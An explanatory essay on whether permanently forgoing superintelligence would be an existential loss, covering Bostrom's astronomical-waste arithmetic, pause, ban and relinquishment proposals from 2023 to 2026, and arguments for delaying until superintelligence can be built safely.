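# Never Building Superintelligence: Would It Permanently Diminish the Future?

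## What it would mean never to build superintelligence

Superintelligence usually means an AI system, or a group of AI systems, far better than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task, including science, engineering, strategy and the design of further AI. Many of the leading AI companies say they intend to build it. Some people want to stop them for a while, others want to stop them for as long as necessary, and a few seem to think humanity should never build it. Would never building it be a safe choice or a lasting loss?

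Never building superintelligence can be called safe because a machine that doesn't exist can't kill anyone. Whether it would also be a loss is harder to establish, because that depends on what humanity could otherwise have become and on whether a future that never happens is a loss to anyone.

### Losing the future without losing anyone

In this debate, humanity's potential means the value of the best futures still open to Earth-originating intelligent life. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), the philosopher Nick Bostrom preferred "Earth-originating intelligent life" to "Homo sapiens" because he saw no reason to think that the boundaries of a biological species match what people have reason to value. Descendants who had altered themselves beyond recognition would still count. An existential catastrophe is either the extinction of this life or a permanent and drastic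 loss of its potential.

The clause about potential also covers catastrophes in which nobody dies. Bostrom explains it with a thought experiment by the British philosopher Derek Parfit, which compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit thought most people would see a bigger difference between peace and the first war than between the two wars. He believed the difference between the two wars was bigger, because survivors could rebuild on a planet that will stay habitable for at least another billion years. Extinction would prevent nearly all of human history, a much greater loss than the additional 1% of deaths.

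If Parfit is right, extinction would be so bad mainly because of the future it would prevent, and an event that closed off the same future while leaving everyone alive might be nearly as bad. Bostrom agrees, and counts "permanent stagnation", in which humanity survives but never gets near the limits of feasible technology, as comparable in seriousness to extinction. He suggests that a stable global regime that blocks further technological change is one way this could happen.

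Parfit's case is about extinction, which takes everything, whereas giving up superintelligence would leave people on a habitable planet for a very long time. Bostrom's most cautious estimate is a billion people at a time for a billion years, or about 10<sup>16</sup> lives of normal length. Someone can agree with Parfit entirely and still think that a world without superintelligence would keep most of what matters. The dispute is therefore about whether the loss would meet the definition by being both *permanent*, meaning that no later generation could undo it, and *drastic*, meaning that only a small part of what was possible would remain. Bostrom also says that an existential catastrophe does not have to be bad all things considered to meet the definition, though he expects most to be bad. Someone could therefore consistently accept that never building superintelligence would be an existential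 catastrophe and deny that it would be bad all things considered.

### Pauses, bans and giving up

People who argue about "stopping AI" often have different things in mind, and the differences lie mostly in how the stopping ends.

A pause ends on a set date or when a condition is met. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, took a small one in late 2026. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), the company delayed pre-training (the long first stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to work on the model's security guardrails. It will wait longer if it is still dissatisfied in January.

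An indefinite ban has no end date, though a later government may lift it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who regard superintelligence as almost certain doom, propose a treaty of unlimited duration. Yet Bostrom (2026) remarks in a footnote to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that even they seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, after some very long delay.

Relinquishment by decision means deliberately giving up superintelligence for good. The computer scientist Bill Joy called for something close to this in the 2000 essay that made "relinquishment" a term in the debate.

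Relinquishment can also happen by drift, without anyone deciding that it should be permanent. A halt that everyone expected to be temporary can stay in place because its condition is never met, or because lifting it is always a little riskier for the officials in charge than keeping it. As a partial example, California barred new nuclear plants in 1976 until the federal government approved a working means of disposing of high-level waste. Nearly fifty years later, the government still had not approved one, and the ban remained. Similarly, a treaty might forbid superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. If a fifth of the field never agrees, the treaty might stay in force for generations, until hardly anyone remembers that it was supposed to end.

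A pause loses only the benefits that would have come during the delay. Relinquishment, whether chosen outright or reached through a pause that never ends, gives up everything that superintelligence would have made possible. But when a government announces a halt, a pause that will end looks the same as one that will become permanent, which is why people who oppose only permanent relinquishment sometimes fight proposals for a temporary pause.

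### From Joy's essay to the proposals of 2026

Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" in *Wired* in April 2000. He was worried about genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics, and he counted machines more intelligent than people as part of robotics. Joy argued that these technologies would mainly require knowledge, rather than the rare materials and large installations that nuclear weapons require. Their products could also copy themselves, so a small group or a single accident might do damage with no natural limit. He proposed limiting the development of the technologies that are too dangerous by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge.

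Joy cited the United States' renunciation of biological weapons as a precedent. It is less helpful here, because a country that gives up germ warfare gives up hardly anything its citizens would have enjoyed. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose forecasts had first worried Joy, responded in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He was willing to relinquish particular dangerous capabilities, but he thought that renouncing whole fields would sacrifice their benefits and require a totalitarian state to enforce.

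Later campaigners asked for much less than Joy had. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter calling on AI labs to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. The institute wanted the pause to last at least six months, but the labs carried on.

The Future of Life Institute's next major appeal, its *Statement on Superintelligence*, was stronger. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported its release the same day, 22 October 2025. The signatories, who now number more than 71,000, call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, not to be lifted until scientists widely agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and there is "strong public buy-in". The statement includes no end date,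 no threshold for either condition, and no body to judge whether the conditions have been met. The proposal is close to a pause in intention but close to an indefinite ban in form, and whether it ended up as relinquishment would depend on how hard the conditions were to satisfy.

The signatories seem to want different things from the prohibition. In the institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), the AI researcher Stuart Russell says the proposal is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. Yoshua Bengio, another AI pioneer, talks about what it would take to "safely advance toward superintelligence", so he evidently expects the advance to happen. The actor Stephen Fry is much closer to "never". He calls superintelligence "a frontier too far" and sees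 no need to reach for it. The evangelical leader Johnnie Moore calls creating such machines immoral and "completely unnecessary". If the objection is that superintelligence is unnecessary, a consensus on safety probably wouldn't resolve it. But Moore is talking about machines "that nobody knows how to control", so he may be open to ones that people could control.

Hardin also gives figures from a poll of Americans that the institute released with the statement. In the poll, 64% thought that superintelligence should not be developed until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and 5% supported the current unregulated development. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, claimed from the second figure that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. That overstates the result, since the 95% presumably includes people with no opinion and people content with ordinary regulation.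 The 64% is better evidence, but it shows support for delaying superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, not for never building it.

By the summer of 2026 the vocabulary had shifted from pausing to "pacing". In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) describes a pause as halting progress and then resuming it, perhaps from a worse position, and considers this a blunder. Pacing means moving faster while security and institutions are keeping up and slower when they are not. The term became popular with *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July letter from 1,386 employees of the leading AI companies. They worried that AI systems might soon do most of the research that produces the next AI systems, and that capabilities would then advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control them. One signatory wrote in a comment published with the letter that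 the labs were "very close" to AI that exceeds even the best people by almost every measure of intelligence.

The employees' request is modest by comparison. They want the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools that a deliberate slowdown would need. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026), stresses that this is a request to prepare and that nobody has to slow down yet. That probably explains how the letter won the endorsement of both OpenAI and Anthropic, and why people who wanted quite different outcomes signed it. Micah Carroll of OpenAI wrote that countries may soon want a coordinated slowdown "or an indefinite ban on AI development". A colleague who posts as viemccoy also signed, but promised to fight "to ensure we don't pause forever", fearing that a bureaucracy of "endless unachievable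 gates" would make a pause permanent without anyone deciding that it should be.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed too, and has since written two essays on the subject. In the first, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he said that not building AI either "deprives humanity of benefits" or hands the technology to authoritarian powers, while building it too fast is reckless. He thought the 2023 proposal for a pause had made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones. He argued that researchers can learn a great deal from current models, and that even an extra year or two of such work could greatly reduce the risk.

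The second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), contains the year's most specific proposal from the head of a leading lab. It outlines legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators placed inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and powers to pace the frontier as a whole. Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. The speed limit would be a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, during which a company may not use a significantly stronger new model to improve later models. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, and The Straits Times links the shorter period to investor pressure to keep up.

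Lifland (2026) estimates in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that the full waiting period of 60 to 90 days would delay the complete automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Gould and Bostock (2026) estimate in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence itself by about four months, and that Anthropic's 14-day version would delay it by 37 days. The effect is small because researchers would keep working during the wait with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. The two estimates agree, but they are not independent, because both rely on modelling by Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project. Lifland also considers his estimate highly uncertain.

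Lifland would go much further than Amodei. He wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, use the time to negotiate an international slowdown, and keep dangerous systems unbuilt until people know with high confidence how to make them safe. Even this restriction is meant to end, as is almost every other one under discussion at the end of 2026. Fry's and Moore's remarks are about as close to "never" as the prominent voices come. An argument that relinquishment would be a disaster therefore counts against very few actual proposals as stated. It has no direct bearing on a four-month delay. It does apply to prohibitions with no end date and vague conditions for lifting them, and how much it should worry their supporters depends on how likely those prohibitions are to become permanent.

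### Whose loss it would be

Whether never building superintelligence would be a terrible loss also depends on whose interests count. Bostrom distinguishes two standpoints, and much of the disagreement about superintelligence comes from people taking different ones without saying so.

An impersonal view counts the good of possible future people whether or not they will ever exist. Suppose everyone alive freely chose to have no children and then lived long, contented lives. On an impersonal view, this would be a terrible outcome, because none of the good lives that could have followed would be lived.

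On a person-affecting view, an outcome matters only insofar as it is good or bad for people who exist or will exist anyway, so it is hard to find anyone harmed by the childless world. But on this view it does matter what happens to a seventy-year-old woman with early Alzheimer's disease whom a superintelligence might cure. A thirty-year delay would deprive her of everything she stood to gain. The happiness of people in the year 3000 would not make up for her loss, because whether those particular people ever live depends on choices not yet made.

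The two views therefore disagree about how much worse relinquishment is than a pause. Impersonally, a thirty-year delay matters little in a future of a billion years, so never building superintelligence is a far greater loss. For the woman of seventy, the two are equivalent because she is unlikely to live to the end of a thirty-year pause.

People have drawn five main positions from these ideas. One, which grows out of Bostrom's work, is that never building superintelligence would itself be an existential catastrophe. Yudkowsky, Soares and many others who worry about extinction can agree that the benefits would be enormous and still say that humanity should wait until it can build superintelligence safely, because even a long delay would lose little of the value of a long future. Accelerationists, who want AI development to go as fast as possible or at least faster than it does now, hold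 that caution is the greater danger. On a person-affecting view, people alive today would lose the most, because they will die of disease and old age if the cures come too late. And on some theories of value, never building superintelligence loses little or nothing, either because merely possible people have no claim to exist or because the best things in human life never needed superintelligence.

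## The view that never building superintelligence would be an existential catastrophe

The argument for this view has four steps, most of which come from Bostrom's work.

1. The resources that Earth-originating life could eventually reach are vast. They include the matter and energy of billions of galaxies, and nearly all of it now goes unused.
2. Only a technologically mature civilisation could turn most of those resources into anything of value. Technological maturity is Bostrom's term for having close to the greatest economic productivity and control over nature that is feasible.
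3. Superintelligence is either a part of mature technology or the way to get it.
4. A future without superintelligence would therefore realise only a tiny share of the value that was possible. If humanity gives it up for good, the loss is both permanent and drastic.

The third step combines two claims. The first is that superintelligence is part of mature technology, which is true almost by definition, since Bostrom lists artificial superintelligent minds among the things a mature civilisation could build. If that were the only connection, humanity might give up superintelligence, still settle other star systems and re-engineer its own biology, and perhaps lose rather little. The argument therefore needs a second, stronger claim, that without superintelligence humanity wouldn't get the rest of mature technology either. Bostrom says that a civilisation of superintelligent machines able to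 invent the remaining technologies quickly would already count as mature. This makes superintelligence sufficient for maturity but doesn't show that it is necessary, since slower routes may exist.

The argument also assumes that the value of good lives adds up, so each additional happy person makes the world better, no matter how many already exist or when that person lives. Bostrom thinks this assumption can be weakened considerably, as long as a significant part of what matters adds up in this way. Theories of value in which nothing important adds up this way are a separate challenge.

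### Counting the lives

The best-known estimates come from Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003), a short article about what humanity loses by putting off settling space. He estimates how many human minds could be supported by computers running on the energy of every star in just the Virgo Supercluster, the collection of galaxy groups that includes the Milky Way.

- The supercluster has about 10<sup>13</sup> stars, and each could power about 10<sup>42</sup> computing operations per second. Together that makes 10<sup>55</sup> operations per second.
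- A human brain performs about 10<sup>17</sup> operations per second, so the supercluster could run 10<sup>38</sup> minds at once.
- If a life lasts a century, that is 10<sup>38</sup> lives per century. A century has about 3 × 10<sup>9</sup> seconds, so each second of delay loses about 3 × 10<sup>28</sup> potential lives, which Bostrom rounds to 10<sup>29</sup>.

The figure for computing power is much more speculative than the number of stars. Bostrom calls the number of stars a rough approximation, but an error of a factor of ten or a hundred would hardly matter here. The computing figure comes from a 2002 manuscript by Robert Bradbury about "Matrioshka brains", which are computers the size of planets built around a star, and it depends on a molecular nanotechnology that nobody has yet developed. Bostrom argues that engineers have at least outlined the mechanisms. He rejected an earlier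 estimate by Milan Ćirković, which was a hundred million times higher, because it relied on using all the energy that now goes to waste and no known technology could come close to that.

Bostrom puts the brain's processing power at 10<sup>17</sup> operations per second "or less", which is cautious if processing power is the right thing to measure. The most important assumption is that a computer running the right program would have experiences. If it didn't, all those stars would be powering computers that experience nothing.

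For readers who doubt this, Bostrom offers a second estimate that counts only biological humans. He supposes that 10<sup>10</sup> of them could live around an average star, which gives 10<sup>23</sup> people at a time and a loss of more than 10<sup>13</sup> potential lives per second of delay. He calls this his most conservative estimate, but ten years later he used a much lower figure, assuming that one star in a thousand would have a planet where a billion people could live, an average of a million people per star. On that assumption, the supercluster would hold 10<sup>19</sup> people, and each second of delay would lose about three billion potential lives.

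Bostrom says that the exact numbers matter less than that they are huge, and this correction, if anything, supports him. Even after a ten-thousandfold cut, a three-second delay would lose more lives than there are people alive today.

All of these figures, though, are rates that measure how much is lost through delay. The Effective Altruism Forum's reference entry *Astronomical waste* notes that writers often use the phrase for the loss from never expanding at all, and suggests "astronomical stakes" for that instead. Bostrom concluded from his rates that safety is far more important than speed, because the stars will last for billions of years. But relinquishment is permanent, so the loss is the whole total.

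### A billion years on Earth

Bostrom estimated the totals in 2013, this time for the whole of the universe that humanity could reach. Converted into lives of a hundred years, they are:

| Future | Lives |
|---|---|
| A billion people on Earth for a billion years | 10<sup>16</sup> |
| Biological humans on planets throughout the accessible universe | 10<sup>32</sup> |
| Software minds throughout the accessible universe | 10<sup>52</sup> |

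The first of these, 10<sup>16</sup> lives, is about a hundred thousand times the roughly one hundred billion people who have ever been born. Bostrom adds that these lives could be considerably better than ours, with less disease, poverty and injustice.

Under straight addition, the first total is still almost nothing. It is one part in 10<sup>36</sup> of the last, about the share of one water molecule in a reservoir of 30 million cubic metres. Improving life on Earth can't close the gap either. If all those people had lives a thousand times as good as the best life anyone has lived, the share would rise to one part in 10<sup>33</sup>.

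The table also shows that going from Earth to the accessible universe multiplies the total by 10<sup>16</sup>, and going from bodies to software multiplies it by a further 10<sup>20</sup>. So someone who thinks people could settle the galaxies without superintelligence would have to say that giving it up loses almost nothing if software can't be conscious, but almost everything if software can be conscious and only superintelligence would let us create it.

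An Earth-bound future would also be limited in time, because the Sun is getting brighter and will make the planet uninhabitable in about a billion years unless somebody intervenes. Bostrom considers permanent stagnation an existential risk partly because it might prevent humanity from outliving its planet.

### Where it falls in Bostrom's classification

Bostrom divides existential risks into four classes, according to whether humanity reaches technological maturity and what happens if it does.

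- Human extinction: humanity dies out before reaching maturity.
- Permanent stagnation: humanity survives but never reaches maturity.
- Flawed realisation: humanity reaches maturity in a way that is "dismally and irremediably flawed", for example by giving way to machines that have no consciousness.
- Subsequent ruination: humanity reaches maturity with good prospects and later ruins them.

Never building superintelligence would most naturally count as permanent stagnation, which Bostrom says can take three forms. Civilisation might collapse and never recover, collapse and recover repeatedly, or plateau without collapsing, with progress levelling off somewhere above today's technology but far below maturity. He thought rapid technological change made a plateau look less imminent, though a stable global regime could still cause one. In a note, he suggests that such a regime might use constant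 surveillance and mind-altering drugs to make its own overthrow impossible.

Medicine, energy and spaceflight could all advance for centuries under a treaty against superintelligence. The treaty would produce a plateau in Bostrom's sense only if those technologies eventually stalled for lack of superintelligence, or if it could be enforced only by stopping research much more generally.

Bostrom says in a note that a technologically mature civilisation doesn't have to use every possible technology, but must be able to develop and deploy each one easily and quickly if it decides to. Suppose humanity has a finished, safe design for superintelligence but never uses it. If it could develop and deploy the other technologies just as readily, it would be technologically mature and wouldn't have stagnated. Its failure would be a flawed realisation, because it would have the means to a much better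 future and not use them. A ban that stops anyone from learning how to build superintelligence is more like stagnation.

The loss could be the same in both cases, but Bostrom defines permanent stagnation purely by what humanity can do, while calling a future dismally flawed takes a value judgement. So classifying an outcome as permanent stagnation doesn't establish that it is bad. Bostrom even allows that an existential catastrophe could be beneficial if it prevented a worse one that was otherwise certain. Someone convinced that superintelligence would kill everyone could see a permanent ban that way.

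### Who holds the view

Bostrom stated this view most directly in an interview with Florence Read, which UnHerd published as *How AI will lead to tyranny* on 10 November 2023. When Read asked about the possible benefits of AI, he said "it would be tragic if we never developed advanced artificial intelligence", and "all the paths to really great futures ultimately lead through" superintelligence. He had begun to worry that fear of AI might grow until it led to a "permafrost" or a permanent ban. He thought this unlikely, though less unlikely than a year earlier, and he still wanted people to be somewhat more concerned about AI than they were.

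In the UnHerd interview, Bostrom says that an existential catastrophe can consist in humanity getting permanently stuck in a "radically suboptimal state", if that state is bad enough. A few minutes later, discussing a permanent ban, he talks about "destroying the future in that way". He doesn't explicitly call such a ban an existential catastrophe, but he comes close to saying so.

His books are less direct. *Superintelligence* (2014) has an even larger estimate of the lives at stake, 10<sup>58</sup>, but it is mostly about how building superintelligence could go wrong. *Deep Utopia* (2024) is about how people might find meaning if it went right.

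Other philosophers who worry about lost potential have mostly meant something broader. Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, describes losing our potential as "getting locked into a bad set of futures". These include extinction, the permanent collapse of civilisation, and dystopias "with little or no value". A comfortable world without superintelligence doesn't obviously belong there, unless one measures it against the cosmic maximum. Ord does count a world that renounces all further technological progress as a possible dystopia, since natural disasters would eventually destroy it, but that world gives up far more than superintelligence. Speaking about precaution in general, he warned in an interview with Andy Fitch for the *Los Angeles Review of Books* that institutions determined never to fail even once might "protectively overreach" and diminish humanity's potential without anyone noticing.

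William MacAskill devotes a chapter of *What We Owe the Future* (2022) to technological stagnation. He mainly worries that a long stall would prolong humanity's exposure to dangers such as engineered pandemics, which is a reason to fear stagnation even for someone who doesn't care whether other galaxies go unused.

Some of the most useful support for this view comes from people on the other side of the political argument. Yudkowsky and Soares confirm Bostrom's impression that they want superintelligence eventually. In *Why don’t you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they write that humanity "should build artificial superintelligence someday". They want a future full of strange new minds, and they describe one permanently locked into the values of 21st-century humans as "outright dystopian".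 Being locked into today's values isn't quite the same as lacking superintelligence, so this isn't a full endorsement of the view that never building it would be an existential catastrophe.

### Is falling short the same as losing one's potential?

A woman who could have been a great violinist but spends a long and happy life teaching mathematics has not suffered a catastrophe. She has left some of her potential unfulfilled, as almost everyone does. It is unclear why the same would not be true of humanity if it flourished without ever building superintelligence.

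Defenders can reply that the definition requires a *drastic* loss, so falling a little short doesn't qualify. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023), the philosopher Hilary Greaves considers definitions on which an existential catastrophe causes the loss of a large fraction of the value of humanity's future. She accepts that "a large fraction" is vague, and says that 90% and 50% would both be reasonable readings. If lives simply add up and the estimates above are roughly right, the loss from staying on Earth easily exceeds both thresholds. The violinist's happy life, by contrast, presumably contains most of the good that any life could have had.

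Greaves also points out a problem with the word "potential". If it means the value of the best future that remains possible, hardly anything can destroy it, because almost nothing ever becomes strictly impossible. She imagines a worldwide dictatorship that has a 1% chance of being overthrown. The best future is still open, yet the takeover surely ought to count as a catastrophe. A ban on superintelligence that has a 1% chance of ever being lifted is similar. So Greaves prefers to measure expected value, which is the value of each possible future weighted by its probability. Applied to a ban, her condition is roughly

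V − V<sub>ban</sub> > α (V − V<sub>extinct</sub>)

where V is the expected value of the future as things stand, V<sub>ban</sub> is its expected value with the ban, V<sub>extinct</sub> is its value if humanity dies out immediately but painlessly, and α is the large fraction, such as 0.5 or 0.9.

V already includes the chance that superintelligence would kill everyone, so people who think it almost certainly would must start with a fairly low V. For them, even a ban that will probably be permanent may reduce V only slightly, or may raise it. On the version of the definition that Greaves favours, a ban must also cause the loss of V to count as an existential catastrophe. If governments adopted a permanent ban because scientists had shown that nobody could ever control a superintelligence, people would expect less of the future than they did before, but the ban would only be evidence of the bad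 news.

If we simply add up value, a billion happy years on Earth differ from extinction tomorrow by one part in 10<sup>36</sup> of what was at stake, so the two outcomes are, for practical purposes, equally bad. This is the hardest consequence for defenders of the view, and they can't avoid it by refining the definition of existential catastrophe. Many people will take it as proof that simply adding up value is a mistake.

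A milder version of the dispute came up in an online discussion of *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, a 2015 paper by Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord. One reader doubted that "catastrophe" was the right word for an event that removed a chance of a vast future, and so a lot of expected value. Another replied that Bostrom had exactly such events in mind, and that the term should cover getting stuck even in a future with "good lives for billions of people".

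The reply is right about Bostrom, but it gives no reason to share his priorities. Defenders usually argue that human feelings don't keep up with large numbers. People don't grieve a million times as much for a million deaths as for one, but nobody concludes that the other deaths don't matter. Perhaps we feel so little about the difference between 10<sup>16</sup> and 10<sup>52</sup> lives for the same reason. This is a fair point about feelings, but it only helps if the missing lives count in the first place, as the million deaths clearly do.

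### Can numbers this large guide a decision?

Multiplying by 10<sup>52</sup> has strange results. Bostrom calculates that even if the estimate had only a 1% chance of being correct, reducing existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point would be worth far more than saving a billion lives. A government that reasoned like this could use almost any speculation to justify almost any sacrifice. Bostrom concedes in a note that very small probabilities and infinite values raise important unresolved problems, which he sets aside.

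Defenders can answer that their argument doesn't depend on tiny probabilities. If there is, say, a one in ten chance that an indefinite ban would become permanent, that is an ordinary risk of the kind people insure their houses against. The amount of value at stake is still speculative. Bostrom's usual defence is that a few orders of magnitude make no difference, which is true of uncertainty about the number of stars, but not of uncertainty about whether computers can be conscious or whether anyone can settle other star systems, because a "no" to either would remove far more than a few zeros from the estimate. If software can't be conscious, the 10<sup>52</sup> figure no longer applies, and if interstellar settlement is also impossible, only Earth and its neighbourhood are left. Defenders can still assign each possibility a moderate probability and multiply. The expected total stays astronomical,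 but it then comes entirely from the cases in which the speculative assumptions are true.

Even if one accepts the multiplication, it helps opponents of a ban less than it appears to, because extinction would lose the same lives as relinquishment. By this calculation, a one-percentage-point reduction in the chance of either permanent stagnation or extinction from superintelligence is worth 10<sup>50</sup> lives. Both risks therefore look overwhelmingly important, and their relative importance depends on the probabilities.

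Some defences of the view don't rely on counting lives. Bostrom quotes the philosopher Robert Adams, who sees the future of humanity as a vast shared project that includes endless quests for knowledge and for a better society. Adams thinks we owe this project some loyalty, and giving up superintelligence forever might cut it short. But he cares just as much about continuity with our own history and traditions, and handing much of the work to minds unlike ours could damage that too.

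A better alternative, I think most readers would agree, begins from ignorance.

Bostrom suggests that we may not yet be able to imagine the best things humanity could do, and that while we are so uncertain, it is valuable to keep our options open and get better at judging them. By this reasoning, it would be a mistake for one generation to renounce superintelligence on behalf of all later ones, however many stars are at stake, and equally a mistake to build a superintelligence that nobody could correct or switch off. A ban that later generations could realistically lift would avoid both mistakes.

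## The view that superintelligence should be built, but only when it is safe

On this view, if the future could last for billions of years, we would lose nearly all of it by never building superintelligence, but very little by building it a few decades late. Several of the most prominent advocates of halting AI development accept some version of this argument and hope that humanity will build superintelligence one day.

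### Why a long future makes delay cheap

*Astronomical Waste* concludes that reducing existential risk matters far more than settling space sooner. Bostrom first considers the case for hurry. If each second of delay loses something like 10<sup>29</sup> potential lives, settling space one second earlier would do more good than almost anything else a person could achieve. He rejects this case because people can also affect whether space is settled at all. Any delay that people could realistically cause or prevent would last for years or decades, and he concludes that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

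Bostrom gives this figure without showing the calculation, but it is easy to reconstruct. Suppose that a good future produces value at a steady rate for at least a billion years.

- A delay of d years loses at most d divided by a billion of the total.
- One percentage point less existential risk adds 1% of the total, in expectation.
- The loss equals the gain when d is 1% of a billion years, which is 10 million years.

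The real exchange rate should favour delay even more, because the future may last much longer than a billion years and a delay loses nothing if humanity would have died out anyway.

On these assumptions, a thirty-year pause loses at most three parts in a hundred million. The pause would be worth it if it lowered the chance of catastrophe from 20% to 19.99999%. Nobody can estimate risks that precisely, so in practice the decision shouldn't depend on the lost time.

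All this assumes that a good life counts equally no matter when someone lives it. If a government discounts future value at 3% a year, as economists often do with money, a thirty-year delay loses almost 60% of the future's value. But the same rate makes most other galaxies worth almost nothing today, because nobody could reach them for billions of years. So anyone who opposes relinquishment because the cosmos is so large can't also use discounting to argue against a pause.

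Bostrom turned his conclusion into a rule called maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. He offers it as a rule of thumb for people who want to do good impartially, and accepts that there are other moral aims. Maxipok favours waiting only when it lowers the total risk of existential catastrophe. Bostrom counts permanent stagnation as an existential catastrophe, so a pause that cut the risk of extinction by two percentage points but raised the risk of permanent stagnation by three would break the rule.

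### Galaxies that move out of reach

A delay also reduces how much of the universe humanity could ever reach. The universe is expanding at an accelerating rate, so distant galaxies keep passing beyond the reach of anything leaving Earth, even at the speed of light. *The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord, 2021) calculates that the region humanity could still affect is a sphere with a radius of 16.5 billion light years, containing about 20 billion galaxies, less than 5% of those astronomers can observe. According to the *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025), the boundary is already closer to us than most of what appears in long-exposure pictures like the Hubble Deep Field.

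About three more galaxies move out of reach every year, or thousands of stars every second. But the yearly loss is only about one part in five billion of what remains. The table compares this with the loss of time in Bostrom's argument.

| Delay | Time lost, as a share of a billion years | Share of reachable galaxies lost |
|---|---|---|
| 30 years | 0.000003% | 0.0000006% |
| 1,000 years | 0.0001% | 0.00002% |
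| 1 million years | 0.1% | 0.02% |
| 10 million years | 1% | 0.2% |
| 100 million years | 10% | 2% |

In *The Precipice*, Ord asks whether the receding galaxies call for a "grand strategy of haste", and answers that the relative loss is what matters. Each year of delay puts three galaxies out of reach. A one in five billion chance of losing all 20 billion galaxies is an expected loss of about four, so anyone who thinks the galaxies are worth hurrying for should care at least as much about tiny changes in the chance of reaching any of them. By Ord's reckoning, a year's delay would be worthwhile if it made spacecraft faster by one part in five billion.

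If the two kinds of loss add up, one percentage point of safety would still justify a delay of about eight million years. The percentages are much the same for spacecraft travelling at 2% of the speed of light or faster. They rely on the standard cosmological model, in which the expansion of the universe keeps accelerating, and Ord says some evidence casts doubt on it. If the acceleration stopped, we would lose less by waiting.

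### A halt with no end date

Yudkowsky and Soares want one of the most drastic halts yet proposed, and they are unusually clear that they don't want it to last forever. Their draft treaty, published in the online supplement to their 2025 book, has unlimited duration, but Article XV lets a country withdraw on twelve months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests. During those months, the country must help inspectors certify that it will be unable to build dangerous AI after it leaves.

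Elsewhere in the supplement, in *Can a monitoring regime last forever?*, they answer that it shouldn't. They guess that keeping humanity permanently just short of the ability to build superintelligence would require "draconian control of people's thoughts and activities", and they would consider it a poor choice even without such control. They want humanity's descendants to explore the stars and become whatever they wish.

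The halt is supposed to last until somebody solves the alignment problem, which is the problem of making an AI system reliably pursue the goals its makers intend. The treaty has no end date because nobody can predict when that will happen. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, Yudkowsky and Soares say that the problem doesn't look fundamentally unsolvable to them. But they think today's researchers are nowhere close, and can't reliably tell a real solution from something that only feels like one. They compare these researchers to alchemists who were sure they knew how to make gold. They favour giving researchers with enhanced intelligence years or decades to work on the problem, though they say they are very unsure this would succeed.

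In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose halting dangerous AI advances until development can proceed without risks such as extinction. People could keep using current, safe AI in the meantime. Scher, Abecassis and their colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded. Malo Bourgon, who also works there, said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that it would be "great" to build a superintelligence at some point if people could properly steer it, and that it could bring an abundance he thinks is impossible otherwise.

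Daniel Kokotajlo, who works with Lifland, would slow the development of superintelligence but not stop it. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July on an essay in which he and his co-authors recommend a "verified slowdown" agreed by the United States and China. Companies in several countries would keep working towards superintelligence and would be open about everything except the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so outsiders could check their work.

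People who hold this view expect so much from superintelligence that they can't treat a permanent pause as harmless, because it would defeat their plan to build superintelligence once it is safe.

### Mistakes that people can correct

Humanity can decide not to build superintelligence this year and change its mind next year, but if it builds one that kills everyone, nobody will be left to reconsider. This gives people who are unsure what to do a reason to wait, even if they don't think catastrophe is likely.

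The same asymmetry helps to explain why Yudkowsky and Soares oppose superintelligence but support most other technology. In *Are you anti-technology?*, they champion nuclear energy and medical trials that deliberately infect volunteers. They even defend burning coal in industrial London, which caused a lot of lung cancer, because they think industrialisation made the world better off. Londoners could count the dead and eventually clean up the air, but building superintelligence gambles with the entire species, and there are "no second chances", as they put it in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*.

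An irreversible choice also takes the decision away from everyone who disagrees with it. The mathematician Olle Häggström writes in *Full speed ahead!* that nobody should make such a choice without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. He admits that requiring everyone's consent would amount to a blanket prohibition. People who disagree with a decision to wait can keep arguing against it, though those who die in the meantime lose that chance.

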